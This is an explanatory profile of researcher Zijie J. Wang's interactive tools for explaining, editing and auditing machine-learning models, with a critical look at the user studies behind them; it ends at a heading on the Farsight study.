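# Zijie J. (Jay) Wang: career, tools and research on human-centered AI

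## Education and first tools for explaining neural networks, to 2021

Zijie J. (Jay) Wang is a machine-learning and visualization researcher who finished his PhD at Georgia Tech in 2024 and then became a safety researcher at OpenAI. He is known for free tools, most of which run in a web browser, that explain AI models, let people edit them, or warn developers about harms their products may cause. On his home page, Wang says his research aims to make AI "more accessible, interpretable, and accountable".

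A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior comes from numbers that a computer has adjusted using examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. After training on enough labeled photographs, a model can sort new ones into "pizza" and "school bus", but nobody can tell why a photograph got its label by reading the model's numbers. Much of Wang's work addresses this problem with interactive visualizations, which are pictures of data or models that change as the user clicks, drags or types. He describes the work as human-centered AI, which means designing AI systems around the needs, knowledge and values of the people who use them or are affected by them.

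His later tools mostly deal with models that generate text or images. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt, which is the text a user or developer gives a generative model to tell it what to produce. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, so that similar items have similar lists. In a 2024 slide deck, *Democratizing Human-Centered AI with Web-Based Visual Explanation and Interactive Guidance*, Wang gives the example of a caption about minions having a lightsaber duel. A model called CLIP turns the caption and a matching picture into two lists, one starting with 0.35 and ending with 0.11, the other starting with 0.36 and ending with 0.09.

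### From Wisconsin to Georgia Tech

Wang lists 2019 as the year of his degree from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. While there, he did research with Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist whose lab Wang still lists among his organizations on GitHub. Their paper was about T cells, the immune cells that doctors extract, grow and return to patients in some cancer treatments. Only activated T cells kill their targets. The usual ways of telling active cells from resting ones rely on added labels, and some require chemically fixing the cells, which makes them unusable for treatment.

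In *Classifying T cell activity in autofluorescence intensity images with convolutional neural networks*, Wang, Walsh and colleagues (2019) instead used the faint natural glow of a molecule involved in metabolism, which almost any fluorescence microscope can record. They had 8,260 images of single cells from six donors. They tested each model on a donor whose cells were not in its training data, because a clinic would see new patients.

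The team got its best results from a convolutional neural network (CNN), a model used mostly for images that detects patterns by sliding small grids of learned numbers over its input. The CNN had already been trained on ordinary photographs, and the team trained it further on the cell images. It averaged 93.56% accuracy across five donors, compared with 87.14% for a simpler statistical model that used standard measurements of each cell. On the sixth donor, whose images the team had set aside until the end, it misclassified 24 of 2,051 cells, an accuracy of 98.83%. However, most of that donor's cells were resting, so labeling every cell as resting would have been 76.5% accurate.

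One of the weaker models in the paper had only two inputs, cell size and total brightness. It classified about 80% of cells correctly but counted larger size as evidence against activation, although activated cells tend to be larger. Wang and colleagues found this mistake, which the accuracy score alone would not have revealed, by reading the model's coefficients. They traced it to differences between donors and to the overlap between size and brightness.

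Wang then entered Georgia Tech's PhD program in machine learning, with Duen Horng (Polo) Chau as his adviser. Chau's group, which Fred Hohman calls the "Polo Club" in his thesis, combines machine learning with visualization to build tools for exploring large datasets and models, according to Georgia Tech's spring 2025 news article *Thesis on Human-Centered AI Earns Honors from International Computing Organization*. Chau and his former student Minsuk Kahng had already worked on GAN Lab, a browser tool for teaching another kind of neural network. Kahng and Hohman joined Wang on his first large project.

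### CNN Explainer

*CNN 101* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) presented a prototype for teaching convolutional neural networks (CNNs) to beginners. The full version followed within months and went online in July 2020. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) described its design and a first user study, and Wang and colleagues presented it that October at IEEE VIS, a visualization conference.

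To find out what learners needed, the team interviewed four university instructors who had taught CNNs, for about half an hour each, and then surveyed people who had studied them. Of the 43 who replied, 19 met the criteria. According to Wang's slides, nine of these 19 named connecting the mathematics to the network's structure among their biggest challenges, and eight named the mathematics inside the layers. Most existing teaching tools either drew the whole network or demonstrated a single calculation. The survey is a reasonable basis for choosing to address that gap, but not for ranking beginners' difficulties, because ten of the 19 were PhD students and the options they picked from came from the instructor interviews.

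CNN Explainer covers only how a trained network classifies a picture. The team left out training, the process that adjusts a network's numbers, because explaining it would have needed a different design, and running it in a browser would have meant downloading many images and waiting a long time.

That network, Tiny VGG, is a smaller relative of VGGNet, a well-known image classifier. It sorts small color images into ten everyday classes, including pizza, koala, espresso and school bus. It labels 70.8% of test images correctly, which is accurate enough for a lesson, though not for a product. Because the network is small, it runs live in the visitor's browser. Visitors don't have to install anything or write code, and the team doesn't need a powerful server to handle many of them at once. Users can upload their own pictures, and the numbers on the screen are the network's actual results for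 the picture they are viewing.

The opening screen shows every layer, with each neuron (a single unit of a layer) drawn as a small heatmap with blue for positive numbers, red for negative ones and white for zero. Hovering over a neuron shows lines to the neurons that feed it. Clicking on one in a convolutional layer fades the distant layers and opens a middle view, where a small window slides across each input and an intermediate result fills in as the window moves. Another click opens the formula, filled in with the numbers currently under the window, so users see where the calculation fits in the network before they see the arithmetic.

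The arithmetic itself is short enough to do by hand. Take a patch of an image two pixels wide and two high, with the values 1, 0, 2 and 1 read row by row. Take also a grid of learned numbers of the same size, called a kernel, with the values 1, −1, 0 and 2. Multiply each pixel by the kernel number in the same position and add up the products:

(1 × 1) + (0 × −1) + (2 × 0) + (1 × 2) = 3

The network then adds a bias, another learned number. With a bias of 1, the output is 4. With a bias of −5, the sum is −2, and the next step, ReLU (rectified linear unit), turns it into 0. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged (ReLU(x) = max(0, x)). The kernel then moves one pixel, and the calculation repeats on the next patch.

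Tiny VGG's kernels are three pixels by three, so each patch takes nine multiplications. If a neuron has several inputs, such as the red, green and blue versions of a photograph, each has its own kernel, and the network adds the sums together before adding the bias. The opening screen shows the effect of ReLU, since the red areas of a heatmap disappear in the ReLU layer that follows.

Pooling layers come next. Each keeps only the largest number in every two-by-two block, which halves the width and height of the grid. The last one leaves ten 13-by-13 grids, which the network unrolls into a single row of 1,690 numbers. The tool has a separate view for this step because learners often overlook it. The network then computes a score for each of the ten classes from that row. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all ten, which gives ten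 probabilities that sum to one.

### What the user study measured

Wang and colleagues tested the tool in a think-aloud study, in which participants say what they are thinking while they use a tool. The participants were 16 students from a large university: seven PhD students, seven master's students and two undergraduates. On average, they rated their own knowledge of CNNs at 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 5. Each student met a researcher by video, heard a five-minute introduction to CNNs and a three-minute tutorial, and then explored the tool freely with a checklist of features. The session ended with a questionnaire and an interview. It took about 50 minutes, and each student received $10.

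The students rated the tool highly. Its average scores out of seven were 6.88 for being enjoyable, 6.37 for helping them learn, 6.37 for their willingness to use it again, 6.25 for ease of use, and 5.94 for being easy to understand. Nine of the 16 said they liked the transitions between the whole network and a single calculation, and the animations were the most popular feature.

Several students used the tool to test their own guesses. One searched the web for pictures that would be hard to classify and found a pizza topped with bell pepper. The network labeled it bell pepper with a probability of 0.71 and ladybug with 0.2, and he suspected that the red dot explained the ladybug label. Another uploaded a photograph of himself, which the network labeled "espresso", and began tracing the heatmaps backward to find out why.

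One student complained that there was too much information at the start and that he did not know where to click. Another found convolution hard to grasp from the animation alone, and the researchers noticed that students generally reported understanding it only after they had read the notes or opened the formula. Others could follow each calculation but did not see its purpose, and asked why a network needs ReLU or why pooling keeps the largest value and not the smallest. The tutorial article below the visualization touches on such questions, but the visualization itself barely addresses them.

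This evidence does not show that people learn more from CNN Explainer than from a textbook or a video. The students took no test before or after, there was no comparison group, and everyone had just heard a short lesson on the subject from a researcher. Students who reported learning something may well be right, but their ratings don't show how much they learned or whether a good diagram would have worked as well. In the prototype paper, Wang and colleagues had planned to randomly assign students to the tool or to conventional materials and quiz both groups before and after. The full paper reports the observational study instead and leaves quantitative tests to future work.

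Rentea, Migut and Krijthe (2025), in *Are Interactive Visualizations in Machine Learning Education Helping Students?*, made the same criticism, that the CNN Explainer study dealt mainly with users' perceptions and not their gain in knowledge. They then ran a controlled test of interactive teaching graphics, using materials of their own. They randomly assigned 40 first-year computing students to read the same texts with either interactive or static graphics. One text covered principal component analysis (PCA), a way of condensing many measurements into a few, and the other covered gradient descent, a procedure for reducing a model's error step by step. Their measure of learning was

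gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

which is the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved. On PCA the interactive group gained 0.53 and the static group 0.32, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.003). On gradient descent the figures were 0.50 and 0.49, even though the interactive group had an extra graphic with no static counterpart. Motivation did not differ on either topic. With 20 students in each group, the experiment could have missed smaller effects. It makes it plausible that a tool like CNN Explainer teaches some things better than a printed page does, but the benefit evidently depends on the topic or on how good the particular graphic is.

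*Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), which Wang co-authored, later made a weaker comparison. It presents a similar tool for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from prompts. In the study, 56 non-experts used both the tool and a popular blog post, in varying order, and 44 preferred the tool. The quiz questions were easy and meant to confirm that people had used each source, so the result again measures preference.

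There is much better evidence that people use CNN Explainer. Georgia Tech reported more than 436,000 visitors between July 2020 and spring 2025. In his dissertation, *Democratizing Human-Centered AI with Visual Explanation and Interactive Guidance*, Wang (2024) lists Carnegie Mellon, Georgia Tech, Duke and the University of Tokyo among the universities with courses that have adopted it. By June 2026 the project had 8,955 stars on GitHub, where a star is roughly a public bookmark. A visit may last only seconds and giving a star takes almost no effort, but instructors who build a tool into a course have presumably judged it worth their students' time.

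### Dodrio

Wang's next explanatory tool, *Dodrio* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021), also moved from overview to detail, but was for researchers who study language models. It visualizes BERT, a language model with 144 components called attention heads. For each word in a sentence, a head computes weights that set how much every other word contributes to that word's representation in the model. Dodrio shows the heads as a grid of circles. Redder circles mark heads whose weights more closely follow the words that matter for meaning, bluer circles mark heads whose weights more closely follow grammar, and larger circles mark heads that are more important in the model. Clicking on a circle shows its weights for a chosen sentence, which the user can compare with the sentence's grammatical structure. In a film review, the team found a head that linked "it" strongly to "film", the word it refers to.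 This example covers only one head and one sentence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. They presented Dodrio partly as a source of hypotheses for later experiments, and had not yet run a user study when they published it.

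## Tools for correcting models and contesting their decisions, 2021 to 2023

CNN Explainer and Dodrio help people see how a model reaches its output, but they don't give people a way to fix the faults they find. Wang worked on that problem as an intern at Microsoft Research with Rich Caruana, Jenn Wortman Vaughan, Harsha Nori and Mihaela Vorvoreanu. (Vaughan and Caruana later sat on his thesis committee, according to Wang's home page.) The project's main paper mentions the internship but doesn't date it. The internship had probably begun by December 2021, when *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presented a prototype. The team also included Peter Stella and Mark Nunnally of NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York.

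The problem came from medicine, where Caruana and others reported in 2015 that models trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern in the records was probably real, since doctors are likely to treat asthma patients sooner and more intensively. But if a hospital used such a model to decide whom to admit, it might turn away asthma patients and deprive them of the care that had kept their death rate low.

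### Models that people can read and edit

The researchers could see this pattern because their model was a generalized additive model (GAM). In a GAM each input has its own curve, and the model adds up the values it reads off the curves:

score = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

Here x1 to xn are the inputs, such as a patient's age or whether the patient has asthma. Each f is the curve for one input, and β0, the intercept, is the starting value. For a yes-or-no outcome, the logistic function turns the score into a probability:

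probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and negative scores give less. In an example with invented numbers, a pneumonia patient aged 102 has an intercept of −2, plus 0.8 for her age and 0.3 for all her other inputs. Her score is −0.9, which gives a 29% risk of dying. If her doctors think the model underrates the danger at her age and raise the age contribution to 1.4, her score becomes −0.3 and her risk 43%. The same edit applies to every patient of that age, but the increase in percentage points varies. A healthier patient whose other inputs subtract 1.0 would go from 10% to 17%.

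Changing the age curve leaves the other curves unchanged, so an editor can see everything the edit did to the model. Researchers have also edited neural networks by adjusting particular neurons, but those edits can change only some of a network's behavior and may have unnoticed side effects.

Wang's tools work with a type of GAM called an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which comes with Microsoft's free library InterpretML. The library's documentation page, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, describes how an EBM learns its curves. The training program takes one input at a time, fits small decision trees (short sequences of yes-or-no questions) to the model's remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of the correction to that input's curve. It cycles through the inputs repeatedly. Because each step is tiny, the order of the inputs doesn't matter, and overlapping inputs, such as weight and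 waist size, are less likely to distort each other's curves. When training ends, the program adds up each input's trees and stores the result as a lookup table with one number for each range of values, so the curves look like staircases. Some pairs of inputs also get their own table.

Wang's studies used this procedure, but the default changed in February 2024. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the program no longer takes the inputs strictly in turn and now smooths the curves, which can improve accuracy but may also change their shapes.

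A readable model can be as accurate as one that is harder to read. Using records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, Wang and colleagues compared a GAM with two popular methods that are much harder to read. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived. The GAM scored 0.853, XGBoost 0.850 and a random forest 0.845. All three models also predicted an implausible drop in risk after age 100, but only the GAM had a graph on which a doctor could easily notice it.

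### GAM Changer

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) presented the finished tool, GAM Changer, in *Interpretability, Then What?* at the data-mining conference KDD. It runs in a web browser or in a computational notebook, a document in which data scientists write and run code. The user loads a trained GAM and a sample of the data, and the tool opens with the curve for the most important input.

In the pneumonia model, that input was age, and past 100 the predicted risk dropped to about that of patients 30 years younger. The data included few people that old, and those who live so long may be unusually robust, but the physicians didn't want to risk denying care to very old patients on such thin evidence. To edit the curve, users drag a box around part of it and pick an operation from a toolbar. They can move that part up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it with one of its ends, set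 it to zero, or make it rise or fall steadily. For the last operation, the tool computes the steadily rising or falling curve closest to the original. The team used leveling to give patients over 100 the same predicted risk as slightly younger ones.

The tool then recalculates the model's accuracy, which users can view for all patients, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for a subgroup such as women. In this case overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but among the 28 selected patients affected by the edit, the model wrongly predicted death for two more survivors than before.

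A separate panel shows what else the affected patients have in common. For every input, the tool compares the mix of values among these patients with the mix in the whole dataset, and lists the inputs with the largest differences first. In a made-up example, if half of all patients but 70% of the selected ones were women, the mixes would be (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3), and the distance between them would be √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. For the patients over 100, sex ranked second among the categorical inputs, because women live longer. The edit therefore affects mainly women, whether or not it is right, and the age curve alone would not have shown this.

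Finally, the user commits the edit, a term from Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. GAM Changer saves a copy of the model with the time, an identifier and an automatic description of the change, to which the user can add the reason. Users can return to any earlier version, and they must confirm every edit before saving the final model with its history. An auditor who receives that file can see which part of which curve changed and when, read the stated reason, and load the model as it was before the change. One data scientist in finance told the team that the history would be a useful reference when writing the documentation that the company's auditors review. However, the usefulness of the stated reason depends on what the editor types, and the editor's name appears only if someone adds it.

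In two more edits to the pneumonia model, the team replaced a sudden jump in predicted risk between ages 86 and 87 with a gradual rise from age 81, and set asthma's effect on predicted risk to zero. Asthma may well raise the actual risk, but Wang and colleagues said that finding out would take further experiments.

A physician on the team also edited a model trained on data from 26,564 children to predict which should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip, worried that it might make children in that range look healthier than they were. Between about 104 and 105.5°F, the predicted risk had many smaller dips that didn't fit medical knowledge, so the physician made it rise steadily instead, explaining,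 "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

Other edits required more medical judgment. For fast breathing, the team wanted the risk to rise with the rate but decided against a straight line, which would have erased a plateau at moderately raised rates. Such rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who are unlikely to need sepsis treatment. The team raised the risk for very low blood pressure because the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases, even though the lowest readings were probably measurement errors. The same team would have made different edits for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms can do more harm than missed cases.

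Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor how it performed there. The paper shows that physicians could make a model agree with their knowledge, but it has no results from patients, so it doesn't show whether the edited model led to better care. Wang's dissertation describes GAM Changer as "deployed by Microsoft". That probably refers to its inclusion in InterpretML, which Georgia Tech's *Student Named as Apple Scholar for Connecting People with Machine Learning* also mentions.

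### Seven data scientists and the case against editing

To learn how practitioners would use the tool, Wang and colleagues recruited seven data scientists through InterpretML's online issue board. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media, and all had built GAMs for their jobs. Each had a one-hour video session that began with an eight-minute tutorial. They then edited a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan, thinking aloud as they followed suggested tasks.

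The seven participants gave the tool an average of 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use and 5.86 for how easy it was to understand, and all of them gave it the top score for enjoyment. They already used GAMs and had volunteered to try a new GAM tool, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well a physician without that experience could use it.

All seven said they had seen patterns in their own models that made no sense, and most already had ways of dealing with them. Some dropped inputs, one trained many versions and kept one that was accurate and had the expected curves, and another had built software that smoothed the curves automatically. Two had to remove odd patterns because US lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and an explanation such as "your income was too high" would sound absurd. Since people change models anyway, a tool that displays and records the changes may make the practice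 safer.

The seven also disagreed about what to change. In the loan model, the predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debt went from 0% to 3% of income. Five thought this made sense, since people without debts often have little experience of repaying any. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway. One said other inputs already covered inexperience, and the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third left the pattern alone, and a fourth refused to change it without asking a finance expert. Another participant considered it more "objective" to retrain a model than to edit it by hand.

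The main objection, raised by a data scientist in finance, was that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Someone editing a model could build a prejudice into a curve or hide a fault. For example, if a lender set the effect of an applicant's neighborhood to zero, the graph would look fair, but income and home ownership might still carry much of the same information.

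GAM Changer's safeguards are the accuracy figures for subgroups, the list of correlated inputs, the reversible history and the confirmation step. These help a careful editor catch mistakes, but Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the safeguards may not stop someone from overfitting a model, adding bias or deliberately manipulating it. They called for guidelines on model editing and research on how to audit and regulate it.

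The accuracy figures are also limited because they come from the same kind of records that the model learned its flawed patterns from. Asthma patients died less often in those records, so correcting the asthma effect could lower the model's measured accuracy, while a harmful edit affecting a small group might barely change it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues treated accuracy on existing data as secondary and wanted to judge an edited model by how it performs in use.

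Wang also worked on a way to fit models to people's judgment without editing the models. *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) lets users browse thousands of decision trees that all perform well and pick those that best match their own knowledge and values.

### GAM Coach

Wang received a J.P. Morgan AI PhD Fellowship in 2022. According to J.P. Morgan's *Zijie Jay Wang*, GAM Changer had won a best-paper award at a 2021 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The fellowship helped pay for his next tool, which was for people affected by models' decisions. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) addressed algorithmic recourse, which means telling a person what they could change to get a different decision from a model.

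GAM Coach lets rejected applicants set their own limits on the changes suggested as recourse, meaning changes that would have led to approval. In a typical case, the bank would have approved a loan $9,000 smaller. One applicant can easily take the smaller loan while another needs the full amount, but earlier methods mostly left developers to guess which changes were realistic.

The search takes advantage of the way a GAM adds things up. Since each input has a limited number of ranges, the tool can work out in advance how much the score would gain if the applicant moved to each range, and give each move a cost based on its distance from the applicant's current value. It then looks for the set of moves with the lowest total cost for which

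current score + total gain ≥ 0

which means a predicted probability of at least 50%. It can choose at most one range for each input. This is an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem for which fast solvers exist. The full version also counts the effects of pairs of inputs.

Suppose an applicant has a score of −0.5 and the following options, all with invented numbers:

| Change | Gain in score | Cost |
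|---|---|---|
| Ask for $12,000 instead of $15,000 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Ask for $9,000 instead of $15,000 | 0.60 | 4 |
| Use less of the available credit | 0.30 | 1 |
| Move from renting to a home with a mortgage | 0.25 | 3 |

The easiest plan is to ask for $12,000 and use less credit, for a gain of 0.6 and a difficulty score of 3. If the applicant marks using less credit as "very hard", the tool multiplies that change's difficulty score by ten, and the easiest plan becomes asking for $9,000, with a score of 4. If the applicant also refuses to go below $12,000, the tool drops the $9,000 option, leaving the $12,000 loan with the mortgage, which has a score of 5.

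If an applicant rates an input "very easy" to change, the search multiplies the penalty for changing it by 0.1, and a rating of "impossible" removes the input from the search. Applicants can also limit how many things a plan may change. The tool offers five plans at a time, and a new search took between half a second and three seconds on a dataset with 120 inputs. Applicants can try out other values with a slider and watch the score move toward or away from approval as they drag it. In tests on three datasets, the plans were closer to the person's actual situation and changed fewer inputs than those of two general-purpose methods, and the search failed less often.

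For the user study, Wang and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They analyzed data from the 41 who correctly answered at least four of eight questions about the tool. Each participant pretended to be a rejected loan applicant and used GAM Coach until they found at least one plan they would be happy with. The researchers logged participants' clicks and asked them to explain their choices.

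Thirty-three of the 41 people chose plans that reflected limits they had set, and the other eight chose the standard plans. They took 8 minutes and 38 seconds on average to find a plan, and typically looked at about 15. Their limits differed widely, which is good evidence against using one set of assumptions for everyone. In six of the chosen plans, the person had marked the size of the loan as very easy to change, and in nine as impossible to change.

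The study is weaker evidence that setting limits leads to better plans. People who asked for more plans also had more to choose from, and some had skipped the first five only because they wanted to see others. The study had no control group, such as one that got new batches of plans without setting limits, so it could not separate the effect of setting limits from the effect of seeing more plans. Participants also had no money at stake and did not have to carry out a plan. They rated the tool 5.02 out of seven for ease of use and 4.90 for being easy to understand, and some found it hard to learn.

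Seven participants reported advice that made no sense. One participant received a plan to ask for $13 more and another to ask for $1,613 less. Another participant found that the decision depended on whether the loan was for a wedding or home improvement. In such cases, the search was working correctly, but the model's curves contained these patterns. Wang and colleagues suggested that developers run GAM Coach on a model before releasing it, and use a tool such as GAM Changer to fix the curves behind any strange advice.

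### Where recourse falls short

GAM Coach treats every input as if it could change alone. But an applicant who uses less of their available credit will probably also see their credit score change, so the plan may require more than is necessary or predict the wrong result. For some people, no realistic plan exists. One participant said their income was fixed and they couldn't "just increase" it.

A plan can also change the decision without making the applicant more likely to repay. For example, opening more credit cards might raise someone's score, and a tool that shows how the score responds makes such tricks easier to find. A bank could exclude those inputs from the search, but applicants would then learn less about how it decides. Wang and colleagues noted that none of them had expertise in law or finance, and that lenders would need to involve experts and applicants before using the tool.

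Advice may also stop working when the bank updates its model. An applicant who spends a year paying down debt may still be refused because the new model has different curves. As a partial remedy, GAM Coach provides a receipt, an idea that Wachter and other researchers had proposed as a contract between bank and applicant. The receipt is a text file containing the date, the applicant's original data, the chosen plans and a hash of the model, a short code computed from the model's numbers that will almost certainly change if any of them does. The bank signs the file digitally so that it can't later deny issuing it and the applicant can't alter it unnoticed. The applicant can then prove to a regulator or a court what the bank offered and under which model. If the bank has since replaced that model and the new one rejects the application, the applicant gets the loan only if the bank keeps its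 promise or someone can compel it to.

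## Tools for generative AI and responsible development, 2022 to 2024

GAM Changer and GAM Coach work only with models that have readable curves, which image generators lack. In 2022, people were learning to control image generators mostly by trial and error. Many added phrases such as "trending on artstation" to their prompts because this seemed to improve the pictures.

### DiffusionDB and WizMap

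Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) published *DiffusionDB*, a 6.5-terabyte collection of 14 million images made with Stable Diffusion and the 1.8 million different prompts used to make them. It is meant to let researchers study how people write prompts and what a model generates from them. Wang and colleagues gave a talk on it in July 2023 at ACL, a conference on language technology.

The images came from the official Stable Diffusion server on Discord, a chat service. Early users typed a prompt and settings into a public channel, and a bot replied with pictures. In October 2022 the team downloaded messages from that August and wrote software to match each picture with its prompt. Each record holds the image, its size, the prompt, the time and the model's settings, including the random seed. It also has a code in place of the user's name and two scores that estimate how likely the prompt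 and the image are to be sexual or otherwise unsafe.

The settings help explain some of the model's failures. The team used CLIP embeddings to find 13,411 images that matched their prompts unusually badly. One user asked for Superman and got a bowl of soup after using −1 for the setting that controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Many of the failures with ordinary settings had very short or non-English prompts. These findings may not apply to beginners, since the people on the server were using Stable Diffusion before its public release and were probably enthusiasts.

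Wang and colleagues also searched the prompts for signs of harmful use. More than 65,000 images came from prompts that named Donald Trump and more than 48,000 from prompts that named Joe Biden. Some of these prompts described a politician "arrested in handcuffs". Other prompts put female celebrities in sexual situations, which the team said could count as nonconsensual pornography, and another described "scientists putting microchips into a vaccine". These examples show that people were trying to make such pictures within weeks of getting access. They don't show how common harmful use was, because naming a politician doesn't prove bad intent and the team did not count the harmful prompts. It is also unclear from the examples whether anyone used the pictures to deceive people.

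The dataset contains unsafe material that the server's moderators and the model's own filter missed. The two scores are meant to help researchers remove it, but when the team checked a sample by hand, about two-thirds of the items the detectors flagged were harmless, and the image detector missed about 70% of the unsafe images.

The main objection to DiffusionDB is that its contributors never agreed to be in it. In the data sheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origins, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not notified the users and that the project had no ethics review. They said that everyone on the server had accepted terms that put the images in the public domain, and that the server's rules banned personal information in prompts. They also replaced usernames with hashes and provided a form for removing images.

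The terms address copyright well but privacy less well. Someone who gives up ownership of a picture has not necessarily agreed to have a month of prompts collected and studied, and the celebrities and politicians in the prompts had not accepted any terms. The hashes hide names, but each user's prompts still carry the same code, and the team recommended using these codes to trace how a person's prompts develop. Anyone who knows a Discord username could compute its hash and look up that person's prompts. The form helps only people who know that the dataset exists, and it doesn't affect copies that others have already downloaded.

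Other researchers used the data. *PromptMagician* (2023) drew on it for a tool that helps people write image prompts. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) analyzed all 1.8 million prompts for gender stereotypes and found signs of demand for stereotypical pictures of both sexes.

*WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) displays millions of embeddings as a map in a web browser. A standard method called UMAP first reduces each embedding to two coordinates, so that similar items mostly stay close together. WizMap then divides the map into squares, repeatedly splits each square into four, and labels every square with words that are more typical of its texts than of the others. As the user zooms in, labels for smaller squares replace those for larger ones. Wang and colleagues mapped DiffusionDB's prompts together with 1.8 million of its images. They saw that a cluster about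 movies was sparser among the images than among the prompts, while a cluster of art portraits was larger. They suspected that Stable Diffusion had trouble with photorealistic faces. They had not tested WizMap with users, and they noted that the labels depend heavily on the size of the squares.

### Angler and the Apple fellowship

At Apple, Wang worked on how developers with limited money should choose which of a model's faults to fix. For *Angler*, Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 Apple employees who build or evaluate models. When the employees suspected a fault, they usually collected similar examples to find out whether the model failed regularly and how much it would matter to users. The team then built Angler for a group working on machine translation, where faults are especially hard to find because the developers can't read most of the languages their models translate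 into and professional translators are expensive.

Angler builds "challenge sets" of sentences that may be causing translation errors. Some sets come from simple rules that require no knowledge of the language, such as checking that a number, web address or emoji in the English also appears in the translation. Others come from topics that users ask about but rarely appear in the model's training data. To find these, the software uses embeddings to place the training sentences on a two-dimensional map and estimates how crowded each part of the map is. A user's sentence that lands in an empty area gets a low familiarity score. The software sorts a sample of the least familiar sentences into 100 topics. The developer can then compare the sets, read the sentences and send the important ones to translators.

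Seven people who worked on translation at Apple tried it with their own English-to-Spanish model and with requests from users who had agreed to share them. The researchers asked them to divide an imaginary budget of 2,000 human-checked sentences among the sets. Most wouldn't give numbers, partly because they had too little time to examine so many sets and partly because they wanted to pick out smaller groups within them. They began by sorting the sets by score, but reading the sentences changed some priorities. One found that much of a set was spam. They also disagreed about values. One wanted to put small businesses ahead of sexual content, while another thought everything users translated deserved equal treatment.

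The study gives good reason to read the data as well as the scores. It doesn't show that Angler finds the worst faults, because nobody checked whether the model translated the unfamiliar topics badly. Robertson and colleagues suggested giving developers a real budget and having translators check the sentences the developers chose.

In 2023 Wang received an Apple Scholars fellowship for PhD students, and Apple listed his field as "Human Centered AI". His adviser, Chau, told Georgia Tech that Wang's work "connects humans and ML systems".

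### Farsight

Angler helps specialists improve a model that people already use. *Farsight*, which Wang worked on as an intern at Google, is for a much wider group at an earlier stage. LLMs take instructions in ordinary language, so a teacher or lawyer can now build an AI application by writing a prompt. These people often have no training in responsible AI, the practice of finding, recording and reducing the harms an AI product may cause. Farsight warns them about possible harms while they are still writing the prompt (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024). The paper received an honorable mention for best paper at CHI 2024, a conference on human-computer interaction, according to Wang's home page.

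The team first met with ten Google employees, each of whom brought a recent prompt and tried early designs. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms when writing prompts, but none of the other six did. The ten liked being able to add and edit possible uses and export the results. They had little interest in a cartoon assistant or the latest AI news. One engineer admitted to not using compliance tools "unless I have to". The participants gave middling ratings to a warning symbol and a list of related incidents, but the team kept both because a warning has to reach people who would never open a separate tool.

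Suppose a developer writes a prompt telling an LLM to translate English into French. The prompt is one of the team's own examples, but the uses and harms below are invented. When the developer runs the prompt, a small symbol above it changes to show neutral, caution or warning. The level depends on how closely the prompt resembles reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 3,000 news reports about AI failures.

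Farsight makes this comparison by computing the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding *a* and each report's embedding *b*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two lists, so only their direction counts. With made-up lists of two numbers, a prompt at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 to a report at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 to a report at (1, 0). Farsight ignores reports that score below 0.69, treats those between 0.69 and 0.75 as remotely relevant, and treats higher ones as moderately relevant. The symbol shows how many reports are in each of the two relevant groups. The database has a cluster of reports about machine translation, so the translator prompt would probably match several.

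Clicking on the symbol opens a sidebar with the headlines of up to 30 matching reports, with the most similar first. Below them, an LLM lists ways that people might use the translator, each with a possible harm. It sorts these into intended uses (a tourist reading a menu), high-stakes uses (a clinic translating instructions for patients) and misuses (a scammer writing to victims in French).

Another click opens the Harm Envisioner. The LLM summarizes the prompt, and the developer corrects the summary, which becomes the root of a tree. The tree branches into uses, then into stakeholders (the people each use would affect), and then into harms. Under the clinic, the LLM might add patients, and under patients, the harm that someone takes the wrong dose. If the developer knows that the clinic treats children, they can change "patients" to "parents of sick children" and have the LLM write new harms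 for that branch. They can also delete unlikely entries, rate each harm's severity and type in their own, with hints such as "increased labor?" in the empty boxes to help them. The developer can then export the tree as a text file to discuss with colleagues.

### What the Farsight study measured

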